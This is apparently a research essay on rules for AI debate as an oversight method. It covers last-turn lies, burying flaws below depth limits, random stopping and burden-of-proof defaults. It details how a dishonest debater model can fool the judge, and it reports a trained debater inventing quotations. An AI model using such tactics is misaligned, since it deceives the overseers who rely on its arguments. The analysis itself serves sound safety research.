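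A ban on new arguments stops a critic from saving its real objection for the end. The judge can enforce it without knowing whether the objection is right, but whether it appeared earlier can be a matter of opinion. Schumacher's *New Arguments in Rebuttals* explains why the American league NCFCA asks judges to disregard new lines of argument but has no written rule against them. For example, a team that has argued that a plan would lengthen waiting times may bring more evidence of this in a rebuttal, but should not add that the plan would also offend an ally. The league leaves such cases to the judge and doubts that it could enforce a rule fairly or quickly enough.

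A liar can exploit this distinction by presenting a new claim as a summary. Suppose Bob says early on that step 4 of Alice's proof needs more justification. In his last turn, he sums up by saying that step 4 fails because it divides by zero when x is 2. The claim about dividing by zero is new and false, but it looks like support for his old objection. A stricter rule would limit the last turn to quotations from earlier turns, which a simple program could check. Bob could still choose misleading quotations, but he could not make a new claim.

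The ban can also silence an honest critic who notices a real error late. In the comments on the post, Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on AI debate, suggested an exception for late arguments that respond directly to a new development. He would also require both sides to set out their whole case at the start. That requirement conflicts with word limits like those of Kenton and colleagues, who allowed Bob at most 150 words for a criticism. If Bob has more objections than fit, a closing rule would permanently exclude the rest.

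Simultaneous final statements address a different part of the problem, the advantage a debater can get from the speaking order. Neither debater sees the other's closing statement before writing its own, so Bob cannot tailor his last attack to Alice's. This is easy to arrange with AI debaters, because the trainer only has to leave the opponent's statement out of the prompt. But each side still makes one statement that nobody can answer. Elasky noted that both may save arguments for it, so simultaneous statements also need a ban on new claims.

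The rules can also reserve a reply for whoever is attacked last, as in the three-turn debates of Kenton and colleagues. Alice can then expose Bob's false accusation, but her reply becomes the last turn, so she can put a falsehood in it. Giving Bob another turn lets him do the same. The reply is safer if it may only point to something the judge can check, such as the line Bob misquoted.

School debate has a similar procedure. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), a debater who formally accuses an opponent of inventing or distorting evidence stops the round, and the judge examines the evidence. The accused loses if the charge is right, and otherwise the accuser does. A school can also first raise such a charge after the round, if it gives notice within 20 minutes of the last ballot, so it can challenge even a quotation fabricated in the final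 speech. The same procedure would suit the invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' debates, since the judge only has to compare two texts. It would not help with false statements the judge cannot check.

### Continuing while a challenge stands

A debate could also run until the dispute is settled instead of stopping after a fixed number of rounds. Chess programs do something similar with quiescence search, which plays out captures until the position is quiet. The search has to end because each capture removes a piece, and only 30 pieces can be captured. In Go, where unsettled fights are common, such a search can take a large share of the computing time.

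The counterpart in debate is to continue for as long as a challenge stands. The 2020 rules already end a debate early when no challenged objection is left, and this change would stop debates from also ending when the depth limit reaches zero. If Alice halves the range and hopes that a six-round limit will protect her, her plan fails because the debate continues to round ten.

However, unlike a possible capture, which depends only on the position on the board, a challenge is a debater's choice. Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a higher chance of winning. A losing debater therefore has good reason to keep challenging and little reason to concede. If Alice may split off one entry at a time, she can keep a dispute over 1,024 entries going for 1,023 rounds. In an ordinary argument she may never have to stop, because every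 reply contains new claims to dispute and new words to define.

No trainer can run endless debates, so there has to be a hard cap. If the cap is forty rounds, Alice can split off forty single entries and leave 984 in dispute, which is hardly better than before. Debates that reach this later limit also take longer. Drawing the cap at random would hide it from her, but she can bury a claim without knowing where the cap is.

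An even-split rule makes open-ended debate much more practical because each round then narrows the disputed claim. If no part may exceed three quarters of the range, the dispute over 1,024 entries ends within 21 rounds, even if the debaters try to prolong it.

Where claims have no measurable size, the trainer could let either debater give up some reward for another round, as Elasky suggested, drawing on earlier work by Barnes and Christiano. This works well against a last-turn falsehood, since Alice needs only one extra round to answer it. It may hurt the honest side when the false claim is buried. If Alice has buried a false entry by splitting off single entries for ten rounds, Bob would have to give up reward for up to 1,013 more rounds to reach it, while Alice would be happy to stop.

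### Writing out the whole argument

The last remedy removes the need for recursion, so no part of the argument lies below a depth limit. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step, and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used the same single challenge for circuits.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, while the judge does far less. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater needs computing time on the order of T log T. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is, if people always give the same answer to the same question. In a million-step argument, Alice writes a million steps and Bob checks them, but a person looks at only one.

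People often disagree, so the method needs more human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, Alice has to estimate how likely a human rater is to find a clear flaw in a certain study, and she says three quarters. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

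The size of the poll depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to changes in people's judgments. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kε. The poll grows with K², so the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. The constants are so large that, even with K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The formula comes from a proof that the method can work, and a practical version would need a much smaller poll. A single debate is guaranteed only a 60% chance of the right verdict, so a trainer would have to repeat the debate.

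The theorems cover only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. Elasky notes that requiring a complete written case restricts debate to the complexity class MA, the problems whose solutions a fast checker can verify from a written proof using random choices. Recursive debate can in theory reach the larger class PSPACE, so this method cannot handle many of the questions that call for recursion.

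A false claim can also survive inside a single step. "This study has no clear flaw" is one line in the transcript, but an expert may need a week to check it, and a hurried rater may get it wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle human judgments that are mistaken on some questions. Alice then gains by making the doubtful steps large and plausible, which again raises the problem of how to measure the size of a claim.

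There is little evidence on how trained models would respond. Kenton and colleagues tried training Alice without an opponent to write her solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Her accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format distracted her from the mathematics. This does not test the method, because there was no Bob to point out a bad step. Their debates with Bob don't test it either, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so the judge had to work out the answer for itself even after Bob found a real error. A single check can settle the debate only if Alice loses for any wrong step, even when her final answer is correct.

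Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, go further and remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. In their main approach, a single system commits to the human judgments its argument relies on, and the verifier checks a sample of them. This works if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction ε of those judgments. The number of checks grows with 1/ε, so a conclusion that can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgments needs on the order of a hundred checks. But if a single wrong entry among 1,024 changes the answer, the verifier would have to sample nearly all of them, whereas in a debate Bob needs only one challenge if he can find that entry.

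## Ending the debate at a random point

A false claim on the last turn helps a debater only if the debater knows, or can guess, that no reply is coming. A trainer can take that knowledge away by ending each debate at random, without restricting what debaters may say. In the simplest version, the debate ends after each turn with the same stop probability s. Debaters may know s, but they cannot tell which turn will be the last. Economists have used random endings since the 1970s to study when people cooperate.

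### Known and random endings in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports experiments in which students played the game. In one version, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the other player 10. Defecting earns a player more in any single round, whatever the other does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

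If the two know they will play exactly four rounds, backward induction rules out cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in round four, so both defect there, and the same reasoning applies to round three and each earlier round.

If a die decides after each round whether to continue, the players have no known last round to reason back from. A player can cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. Let δ be the chance of continuing. Cooperating with such a player earns 65/(1 − δ) points on average, while defecting at once earns 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54.

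Dal Bó compared the two kinds of ending with 390 students. Some played exactly four rounds. Others played until a four-sided die ended the game, which also gives four rounds on average. In round four, students cooperated 34.6% of the time with the die. With the known end they cooperated 10.6% of the time, about as often as in single-round games. The known end also lowered cooperation in round one, from 46.2% to 34.6%.

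A random ending did little to encourage cooperation when the chance of continuing was too low. When that chance was 0.5, below the threshold of 0.54, both players cooperated in only 3.2% of rounds. With slightly different payoffs that lowered the threshold to about 0.45, they did so in 18.8%. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play 23 to 77 games each and found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience where, in theory, it could not be sustained.

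Experience also teaches people to exploit a known end. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students play up to 30 games of known length. In the eight-round version with the mildest temptation to defect, cooperation in the last round fell from 9% in the first 15 games to 3% in the rest, while cooperation in the first round rose from 80% to 88%. The students learned to defect at the end first, then gradually began defecting earlier. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games. A debater in training plays far more games than these students, so it has more chance to learn where the end is.

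### When a new lie pays

These results do not carry over directly to debate. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain from cooperating, and the fear of losing that gain later stops them from defecting now. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* defines debate as a zero-sum game, so the debaters have no joint gain to protect. They also earn no reward until a single verdict at the end decides all of it. Random stopping can therefore deter a lie only by making it likely that the opponent will get to answer it.

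The last turn can also be worth more in a debate than in Dal Bó's game. Defecting in the game's final round adds at most 35 points to what the player has already earned, but a lie in the last turn of a debate can reverse the result.

Suppose Alice is considering a new lie in her next turn. Let u be her chance of winning if she tells it and the debate stops there, a her chance if Bob gets to answer it, and h her chance if she doesn't tell it. The lie pays when

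su + (1 − s)a > h,

which is the same as s > (h − a)/(u − a).

Suppose Alice wins 90% of the time if her lie goes unanswered, 10% if it is answered, and 30% if she doesn't lie. Lying then improves her chances if the stop probability s is above 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A debate lasts 1/s turns on average, so deterring this lie takes an expected length of at least four turns. If Alice knew which turn was last, the same lie in that turn would raise her chance of winning from 30% to 90%.

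The required length depends heavily on the other two figures. The table keeps the win rate of an unanswered lie at 90%.

| Win rate without the lie | Win rate if Bob answers it | Highest stop probability that deters it | Shortest expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.625 | 1.6 turns |
| 30% | 10% | 0.25 | 4 turns |
| 30% | 20% | 0.14 | 7 turns |
| 30% | 25% | 0.077 | 13 turns |
| 15% | 10% | 0.0625 | 16 turns |
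| 10% | 10% | None | None |

In the last row, Alice is losing so badly that being caught in a lie can't make her result any worse, so she gains from lying at any stop probability above zero. Random stopping is therefore weakest against a debater who has to defend a false answer and expects to lose, while a debater who is already winning needs little deterrence.

Random stopping also depends on effective replies. The liar's opponent has to notice the lie, have room to explain it, and convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, Bob kept inventing quotations even in debates where Alice always had a rebuttal. The chance of the debate ending before she could answer those fabrications was already zero. If they still served Bob at least as well as honesty, no random ending could have deterred them. A stronger judge, or a quicker way to check quotations, would have helped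 more.

### Keeping the stop probability constant

A random length is not enough by itself. Suppose the trainer picks a length of one, two, three or four turns with equal probability. At the first turn, the debate has a one-in-four chance of ending there. If it continues, three lengths remain, so the second turn ends it with a chance of one in three. Alice's lie then does as follows:

| Turn | Chance that the debate stops after this turn | Win rate with the lie | Win rate without it |
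|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 37% | 30% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% | 30% |

On average, a debater gains nothing by lying at the first turn but gains by lying from the second turn on. A longer range only delays the point at which lying becomes worthwhile. If the trainer picks from 1 to 20 turns with equal probability, a debate that reaches turn 18, 19 or 20 still has more than a one in four chance of ending on that turn, and 15% of debates reach turn 18.

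Ending the debate with the same probability after every turn avoids the problem. The debate's length then follows a geometric distribution. The expected number of remaining turns is the same however long the debate has lasted, so Alice gains nothing by saving her lie for later. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023), a paper on training several AI agents together, suggests geometric lengths for a similar reason, to avoid odd behaviour in the last period of a fixed-length game.

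In practice, a geometric debate needs a hard cap because it could otherwise run for a very long time. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) capped each match of their prisoner's dilemma tournaments at 30 rounds. With a 10% stop probability per round, about 4.7% of matches would reach that cap. With a 25% stop probability per turn and a cap of 20 turns, 0.4% of debates would reach the cap.

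A debater who knows the cap can lie safely in the final turn. The turn before it is also vulnerable, because a debater who expects the opponent to finish with an unanswerable lie has less to lose by lying first. Discarding debates that reach the cap does not solve this, because a lie in the turn before the cap would then go unanswered in every debate that still counted. It is better to set the cap so high that debates almost never reach it, since each additional turn cuts the chance of reaching it by a quarter.

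Economists have disputed whether a game with a maximum length can stand in for an endless one. Normann and Wallace, in a 2004 experiment on different endings, cite the objection that people know an experimenter cannot continue for ever and can therefore reason backwards from some last round. This matters less for debate than for theories of cooperation, because deterring a new lie requires only that a reply be likely enough, and a reply is still likely enough at turn five of a debate that must end by turn twenty.

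### A fixed limit that nobody announces

A possibly simpler alternative is to fix the length and not tell the debaters what it is. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) compared this with known and random endings, using people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One group knew that the game would last 22 rounds. A second group was told only that it would last at least 22, and played 28. Two other groups had 22 guaranteed rounds followed by a random ending, with a continuation chance of 1/6 in one and 5/6 in the other.

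Cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds when pairs knew which round was last, but did not fall comparably in the other groups. By this measure, the hidden limit worked about as well as the random endings. Over the first 22 rounds, cooperation averaged 42% with the known end, 51% with the hidden limit and about 60% with the random endings, but with only ten pairs in each group, these differences were not significant.

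Language models have also cooperated through the last round of a game when they were not told which round would be last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt gave the number of the current round but not the total. Cooperation averaged between 89% and 95% through round 15. The paper's first version compared this result with the theory for a known last round. That comparison has since been corrected, because the theory does not apply when players have no information about when the game will end.

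Neither experiment had players play a series of such games, so they couldn't learn the length from experience. The abstract of a later version of Normann and Wallace's work, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), suggests that people may need to repeat the whole game before they start reasoning backwards from its end. Reinforcement learning repeats the whole debate, so debaters can learn a fixed length even if no prompt mentions it. A hidden fixed limit is therefore useful for testing a debater once or twice, but not for training it.

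Dal Bó also objects to hidden lengths because the experimenter cannot control what players believe about the chance of continuing. A model that guesses it is near the end may lie in turn three of a ten-turn debate. Random stopping lets the trainer announce the true probability, but models may not respond to it sensibly. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's design with six language models. At an expected length of four rounds, the models cooperated 38% of the time with a random ending and 24% with a known one. The whole increase, which resembles the human result, came from two Claude models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less under the random ending, and two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost never cooperated under either ending.

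The models also responded to the wording more than to the probability. When the prompt gave the chance of continuing as zero, which makes the game a single round, they cooperated 33% of the time. When the prompt said there would be one round, they cooperated 16% of the time. Raising the continuation chance from one half to three quarters made almost no difference.

Payne and Alloui-Cros found that models considered the future more. They told the models the stop probability before every move and asked for reasons, and the models often mentioned it. In one match with a 25% stop probability, a Gemini model defected, citing the chance that the game would end as a reason to put short-term points first. Across the tournaments, Gemini adapted to shorter games, whereas OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this lost them many points.

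All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none had trained on the games. The results suggest that a trainer should not count on an announced stop probability alone to change behaviour. The debater would have to learn, through repeated rewards from debates that end at random, that its opponent usually gets to answer a late lie.

### The cost in noise

Random lengths make the reward noisier, because the same statement can win or lose depending on when the debate stops. With a stop probability of 0.25 from the first turn, a quarter of debates end before Bob has spoken. Alice's opening answer, which training is supposed to improve, then goes unchallenged. The trainer can avoid this by guaranteeing each side a turn before the debate can stop.

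Debate length varies more as the average length increases. At a stop probability of 0.05, the average is 20 turns, but about 23% of debates end within five turns and about 5% last longer than 60. The long debates take more compute to run, and the trainer learns little about deep disputes from the short ones.

The trainer can remove much of the luck by collecting more verdicts. It lets every debate run to the cap, asks the judge for a verdict after each turn, and averages the verdicts, weighting each by the chance that the debate would have ended there. With a stop probability of 0.25, the first four verdicts get weights of 25%, 19%, 14% and 11%. Since debaters cannot influence the draw, their incentives are the same on average as with a real random stop.

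Existing debate research offers little guidance on how well ending a debate at random would work. In the formal model from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate paper, for example, the number of rounds depends on the length of the question, and the judge gives a verdict only after the last round. The model's guarantees therefore do not apply to a debate that ends early.

### Flaws that take many rounds to reach

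Random stopping does much worse against burial, where one reply is not enough to expose the flaw. Suppose Alice has hidden a flaw that takes ten more rounds to expose, and the trainer decides at random once per round whether to stop the debate. With a stop probability of 0.25, just low enough to deter the earlier lie, the debate reaches the flaw with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With a stop probability of 0.05, that rises to about 60%, but the debate lasts 20 rounds on average. A fixed debate of 20 rounds would reach the flaw every time.

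If exposing a lie takes m more rounds, the chance of exposure is (1 − s)ᵐ. With the same win rates as before, deterrence requires this chance to be at least 75%, so the expected length of the debate has to be roughly three and a half times the depth of the flaw. For a flaw ten rounds deep, that is about 35 rounds.

The last column of the table gives the penalty, in wins, that would make the buried lie break even if the debater incurred it whenever the debate exposed the flaw.

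| Stop probability | Expected length | Chance of exposing the flaw | Win rate with the buried lie | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 rounds | 6% | 85% | 9.9 |
| 0.10 | 10 rounds | 35% | 62% | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 rounds | 60% | 42% | 0.2 |
| 0.0284 | 35 rounds | 75% | 30% | 0 |

If Alice knows that the limit is ten rounds, she can place a flaw eleven rounds deep and be certain that it is safe. If the debate instead stops at random, after ten rounds on average, it has about a 31% chance of reaching that flaw. But if the rules let Alice split off one entry at a time, she can place a flaw in the 1,024-entry count 1,023 rounds deep, and no practical stop probability would give Bob a real chance of reaching it.

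A trainer can combine a guaranteed minimum number of rounds with a random ending, as experimenters already do for other reasons. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) had language models play 200 guaranteed rounds of several games, after which each game continued with probability 0.75. In a debate about the 1,024 entries with even splits, the trainer could guarantee the opening round and ten rounds of recursion, then stop with probability 0.25 after each further round. Such debates would always have time to reach a single entry. They would last at most 14 rounds on average, compared with 20 for a constant stop probability of 0.05, under which the debate ends before reaching the flaw 40% of the time. The minimum has to be long enough to reach the deepest flaw the rules allow, so this design needs an even-split rule or something like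 it.

Where such a minimum would take too many resources, the trainer could make up for rare exposure with a large penalty. At a stop probability of 0.25, Alice would have to lose about ten times the value of a win whenever the debate exposed her flaw. In theory, this penalty has little effect on honest debaters. If the judge wrongly condemns 5% of true claims at the end of a full-depth debate, an honest asserter is penalized in about one debate in 355, an average loss of 0.03 wins per debate.

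Learning from such a penalty is harder. If a training procedure compares eight debates at a time and Alice buries a flaw in all of them, about 63% of these groups contain no debate in which the flaw is exposed, so they provide no training signal against burial. Some procedures also divide the rewards in each group by their spread, which largely cancels the effect of increasing a rare penalty. Even if a penalty did deter burial, the judge would still not know how to decide the 94% of debates that stop before reaching the flaw.

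## Who carries the burden of proof for an unresolved claim

When a debate ends before a claim is settled, the judge needs a default, which is a rule for deciding which side wins on an unresolved claim. Courts need such a rule too. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that when evidence is thin or contradictory, a court still decides the case by applying the burden of proof, which determines who bears the consequences when a fact remains unproven.

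A debate can use any of four defaults for an unresolved claim. The claim can count against its asserter, so that the judge rejects it, or against its challenger, so that the judge accepts it. The rules can also let the judge decide by how plausible the claim looks. Or the judge can rule the claim "undetermined", and neither side wins.

### A thousand claims

Suppose asserters make 1,000 claims, 600 true and 400 false. Debate settles most of them correctly, but 100 true claims and 50 false ones are still unresolved at the depth limit. A judge who accepts all the unresolved claims makes 50 errors, and one who rejects them all makes 100. A judge who goes by impression, accepting 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones as in the earlier example, makes 60. A judge who rules them all "undetermined" makes no errors but leaves 150 questions unanswered.

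Because two thirds of the unresolved claims here are true, accepting them by default produces fewer errors than rejecting them. Rejection is still the better default if accepting a false claim does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a true one. That could easily be so for claims that a program is safe to run.

But these figures assume that debaters ignore the default. Under acceptance, an asserter with a false claim wins whenever it can keep the claim unresolved, so liars have reason to bury all 400 false claims. Under rejection, challengers have reason to stall on all 600 true ones. If they can delay every debate they would otherwise lose, the results are:

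| Default for unresolved claims | Before debaters adapt | After they adapt, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 50 false claims accepted | 400 false claims accepted |
| Reject | 100 true claims rejected | 600 true claims rejected |
| Judge's impression | 40 true claims rejected, 20 false ones accepted | 240 true claims rejected, 160 false ones accepted |
| Undetermined | 150 questions unanswered | 1,000 questions unanswered |

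The depth limit alone produces the first column of results. The second column requires debaters to respond to the default, which they can learn to do from their rewards even if nobody tells them the rule or the number of rounds.

Choosing a default therefore means choosing which side gains from delay. Under the last two defaults, the side that is wrong gains. In the earlier example, delay raised a liar's chance of winning from 5% to 40% with a judge who went by impression. If "undetermined" counts as half a win for each side, delay helps the liar even more, raising their expected score to 50%. However, the judge's impression is the only one of the four defaults under which a true unresolved claim does better than a false one.

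### Giving the burden to the side that controls the pace

The side with more control over how quickly a debate reaches something checkable should usually bear the burden of proof. In recursive debate this is the asserter, who decides how to split each claim.

Suppose the earlier count over 1,024 entries has ten rounds and no rule requiring even splits. If the judge rejects unresolved claims, a lying Alice gains nothing by splitting off one entry at a time, because she loses with 1,014 entries still in dispute. An honest Alice can halve the range each round and reach a single entry in ten rounds, whatever Bob does. Rejecting unresolved claims by default therefore gives Alice a reason to split evenly without anyone having to measure the parts. This is especially useful for ordinary arguments, where a rule about size is hard to write but Alice may have a fair idea of which parts she could prove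 in the remaining rounds.

With only six rounds, the same default lets Bob defeat a true count by never conceding, because 16 entries remain even if Alice halves the range each time. Rejecting unresolved claims works only if the budget is large enough for an honest asserter to finish. It also encourages Alice to give answers she can prove quickly, which may not be the most useful ones.

Rejecting unresolved claims also weakens last-turn falsehoods. In a 2020 forum discussion, *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski objected that debaters who know the length of a debate can make indefensible statements at the very end. Paul Christiano answered that a judge with no rounds left should accept "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are self-evident. A fact that a debater invents in the last turn then doesn't help them unless the judge finds it obvious. Demski had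 considered and rejected the opposite rule, used in school debate, that a statement stands unless someone refutes it or it is patently false. Under that rule, every plausible lie in the last turn would stand.

The judge's instructions in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues apply the stricter approach to one kind of claim. If Alice cites an advanced result without proving it, this counts against her.

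But Bob also makes claims, such as when he accuses Alice of dividing by zero in step 4. If he had no burden, he could say there must be a mistake somewhere and wait for the limit. Some legal systems deal with this by separating two burdens. The burden of production requires a party to present enough evidence to put a matter in dispute, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the matter is still in doubt at the end. Debate rules could similarly require Bob to name a particular step and say what is wrong with it before Alice has to prove the step is right. He could still stall by attacking one sound step after another, but each attack would have to be specific enough for her to answer.

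The legal rules have exceptions that also suit debate. Each party normally has to prove its own claims, but *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* notes that courts can take into account how hard it is to prove a negative. In the earlier example of a new drug in a hospital, Alice claims that nothing else explains the fall in deaths. She cannot rule out every other explanation, however many rounds the debate has, so it is more reasonable to make Bob propose one, such as a change in which patients the hospital admitted, and have Alice answer it. The law also makes exceptions for weaker parties, such as consumers. A trainer might similarly ease the burden on a debater that is much less capable than its opponent or has less information.

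According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, American policy debate gives the last speech to the side with the burden of proof, to compensate for that burden. In the four-turn Qwen debates, Alice had to convince the judge, but Bob had the last word. If unresolved claims count against Alice, giving her the last turn would be fairer. It would also be less dangerous than giving a debater the last turn usually is, because new unsupported claims would not help her.

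### What the 2020 rules told the judge

Barnes and colleagues mostly left unresolved claims to the judge's impression, but their instructions depended on why the debate ended. If the debaters had conceded every objection while they still had rounds left, they told the judge to assume that each conceded objection would more likely than not have held up in a further debate, and that there were no obvious objections to anything else. If the debate had reached the depth limit, they did not tell the judge to assume either of these things.

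In both cases, the judge was told that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. Strong evidence that a debater had lied or misled should therefore decide the debate, and the judge could treat anything both sides agreed on as true. Looking for a single lie is easier than weighing two long arguments, but it does not expose Alice when she splits off one entry at a time, because her only false count is the one the judge can't check.

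The team was fairly sure that its instructions about conceded objections were wrong. The meaning of a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to conclude from it. For example, suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when its opponent raises a minor objection that would succeed 30% of the time. If the honest debater challenges the objection, the whole debate depends on it, and its chance of winning falls to 70%. If conceding leaves it with 85%, it will concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although it probably wasn't.

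In a discussion with Demski, Christiano proposed that if nobody challenges a statement with N rounds left, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N rounds. He added that even after training, the judge can conclude only that neither side expects to gain much from such a debate. This inference gets weaker as the rounds run out. If two debaters give conflicting answers and no time remains, the judge can infer nothing from the lack of a challenge. The judge should then give a best guess as "I don't know but I suspect X" rather than "definitely X".

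Under this approach, a debater benefits from choosing arguments that fit the remaining rounds. Christiano reported that a side usually wins if its arguments can be conclusively supported in the available depth and the other side's arguments leave the opposite conclusion just as reasonable. This gives a debater making a claim some of the same incentive as rejecting unresolved claims by default would, but true claims that need more rounds still have a chance of being accepted.

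The 2020 rules did not let the judge declare a draw, so the forced draws that Barnes and colleagues feared would in practice have left the judge to guess. An obfuscated argument could help a liar even more than a draw, because the team's framework assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, which put the burden of proof for such arguments on the challenger.

If the asserter bore the burden of proof, honest arguments as long as the dishonest ones would also fail. Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge can hardly tell the two apart, because any step someone checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost any step in a dishonest one. Prover-estimator debate has part of this problem, because its guarantee depends on stability assumptions, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also notes.

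### Earning the verdict "undetermined"

Some researchers would rather let the judge decline to answer. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research agenda, drafted for Anthropic and New York University, in which a debate can go undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This is meant to keep obfuscated arguments from winning just because the judge has to choose a side. Sam Bowman, who helped write the agenda, goes further in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wants the judge to be confident only when it has fully satisfactory reasons for an answer, even if one side clearly debated better. The experiments in the update did not test undecided outcomes, because the judge had to pick one of two answers.

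*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) applies the idea to individual exchanges. Its adjudicator, a language model that takes no part in the argument, reviews each challenge and the reply to it, then upholds one of them or calls the exchange unresolved.

A trainer still has to decide how to reward an undetermined debate. Kenton and colleagues had no "undetermined" verdict. They had the judge vote eight times and gave Alice and Bob each a reward equal to their share of the votes. If the judge is split evenly, each gets half, so a debater who expects to lose gains by making the judge unsure. Discarding undetermined debates has a similar weakness, because Alice's lies would never lower her score when they left the debate undetermined, but would still raise it when they fooled the judge.

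The proposal by Irving and colleagues avoids some of this by requiring a debater who claims that a question can't be answered to prove it. Suppose Alice says that nobody can tell whether Bali or Alaska is the better holiday because the two are too different to compare. Bob can defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including those the judge finds hard to compare with it. In the 100-move debate described earlier, Alice has to prove her claim by defending it successfully against Bob.

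Irving and colleagues use two small game trees to show when such a plea can succeed. In each game, Max moves first and wants a high final score, then Min replies and wants a low one. The debate is about whether the score will be 4 or less if both play perfectly, and it is limited to two moves.

- In one tree, some lines continue to a third move, but Min can end the game within two moves at a score of 4 or 2. This proves that the score is at most 4, so a plea of ignorance fails.
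- In the other tree, Max can move to a position where Min has to end the game at 10 or let it continue to a third move. Min lets it continue, and the debate stops there. The true score is 5, but two moves cannot show this, and Max has proved as much.

A debater's plea that a question is too hard to settle is harder to test when debaters can choose how long a line of argument will be. Suppose Alice says that ten rounds are too few to settle a count over 1,024 entries. If she also controls the splits, she can split off ten single entries, point to the 1,014 that remain and win, even though ten halvings would have settled the count. The rules should therefore let Bob choose the splits when Alice pleads ignorance. He halves the range, she picks the half to dispute, and after ten rounds the judge can check one entry. If Bob's best attempt still fails, Alice's plea is much better evidence that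 the question is too hard.

The judge still has to balance accepting too many pleas of ignorance against accepting too few, and Irving and colleagues concede that this balance is hard to measure. If 900 of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example ended in pleas, the trainer would notice, but could not tell from the other 100 verdicts which questions should also have ended in pleas. They consider a false answer far worse than no answer: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

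The judge also has options between a full verdict and none. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters could state how confident they are in each. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated their confidence in it. Alice could defend "probably" in fewer rounds than "certainly", and the judge would have less reason to treat her claim as all or nothing.

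### When the judge can hear only two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), an economics paper, solves exactly for the best rules in a very short debate. In its model, five facts bear on a decision. Each favours one of the two debaters, Alice or Bob, and the right verdict goes to whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts, but the judge knows none. Debaters can reveal only facts in their own favour and cannot lie about them. The judge has time to hear only two facts, so it needs rules for what to conclude about the other three.

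There are 32 possible combinations of facts. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead to a wrong verdict:

| Rule | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Alice wins by revealing any two facts in her favour | 10 |
| Each debater reveals one fact at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| Alice reveals two facts, under the best rule | 4 |
| Alice reveals one fact and Bob replies with one, under the best rule | 3 |

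The simplest rule fails whenever exactly two facts favour Alice, which happens in ten combinations. The best rule for a single speaker requires Alice to reveal either two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. If three facts favour her, she always has such a pair. If only two do, they form an acceptable pair in just four of the ten cases. This stricter standard of proof removes six errors without rejecting any true case, and the judge hears no more than before.

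When Bob can reply, the outcome under the best rule depends on what he leaves out. If Alice reveals fact 1, he can win only by showing that fact 2 favours him. Revealing fact 4 does not help, because his failure to produce fact 2 suggests that it favours Alice. People seem to reason similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein told 38 students that an opponent had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok. The students had evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but could present evidence from only one city. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%.

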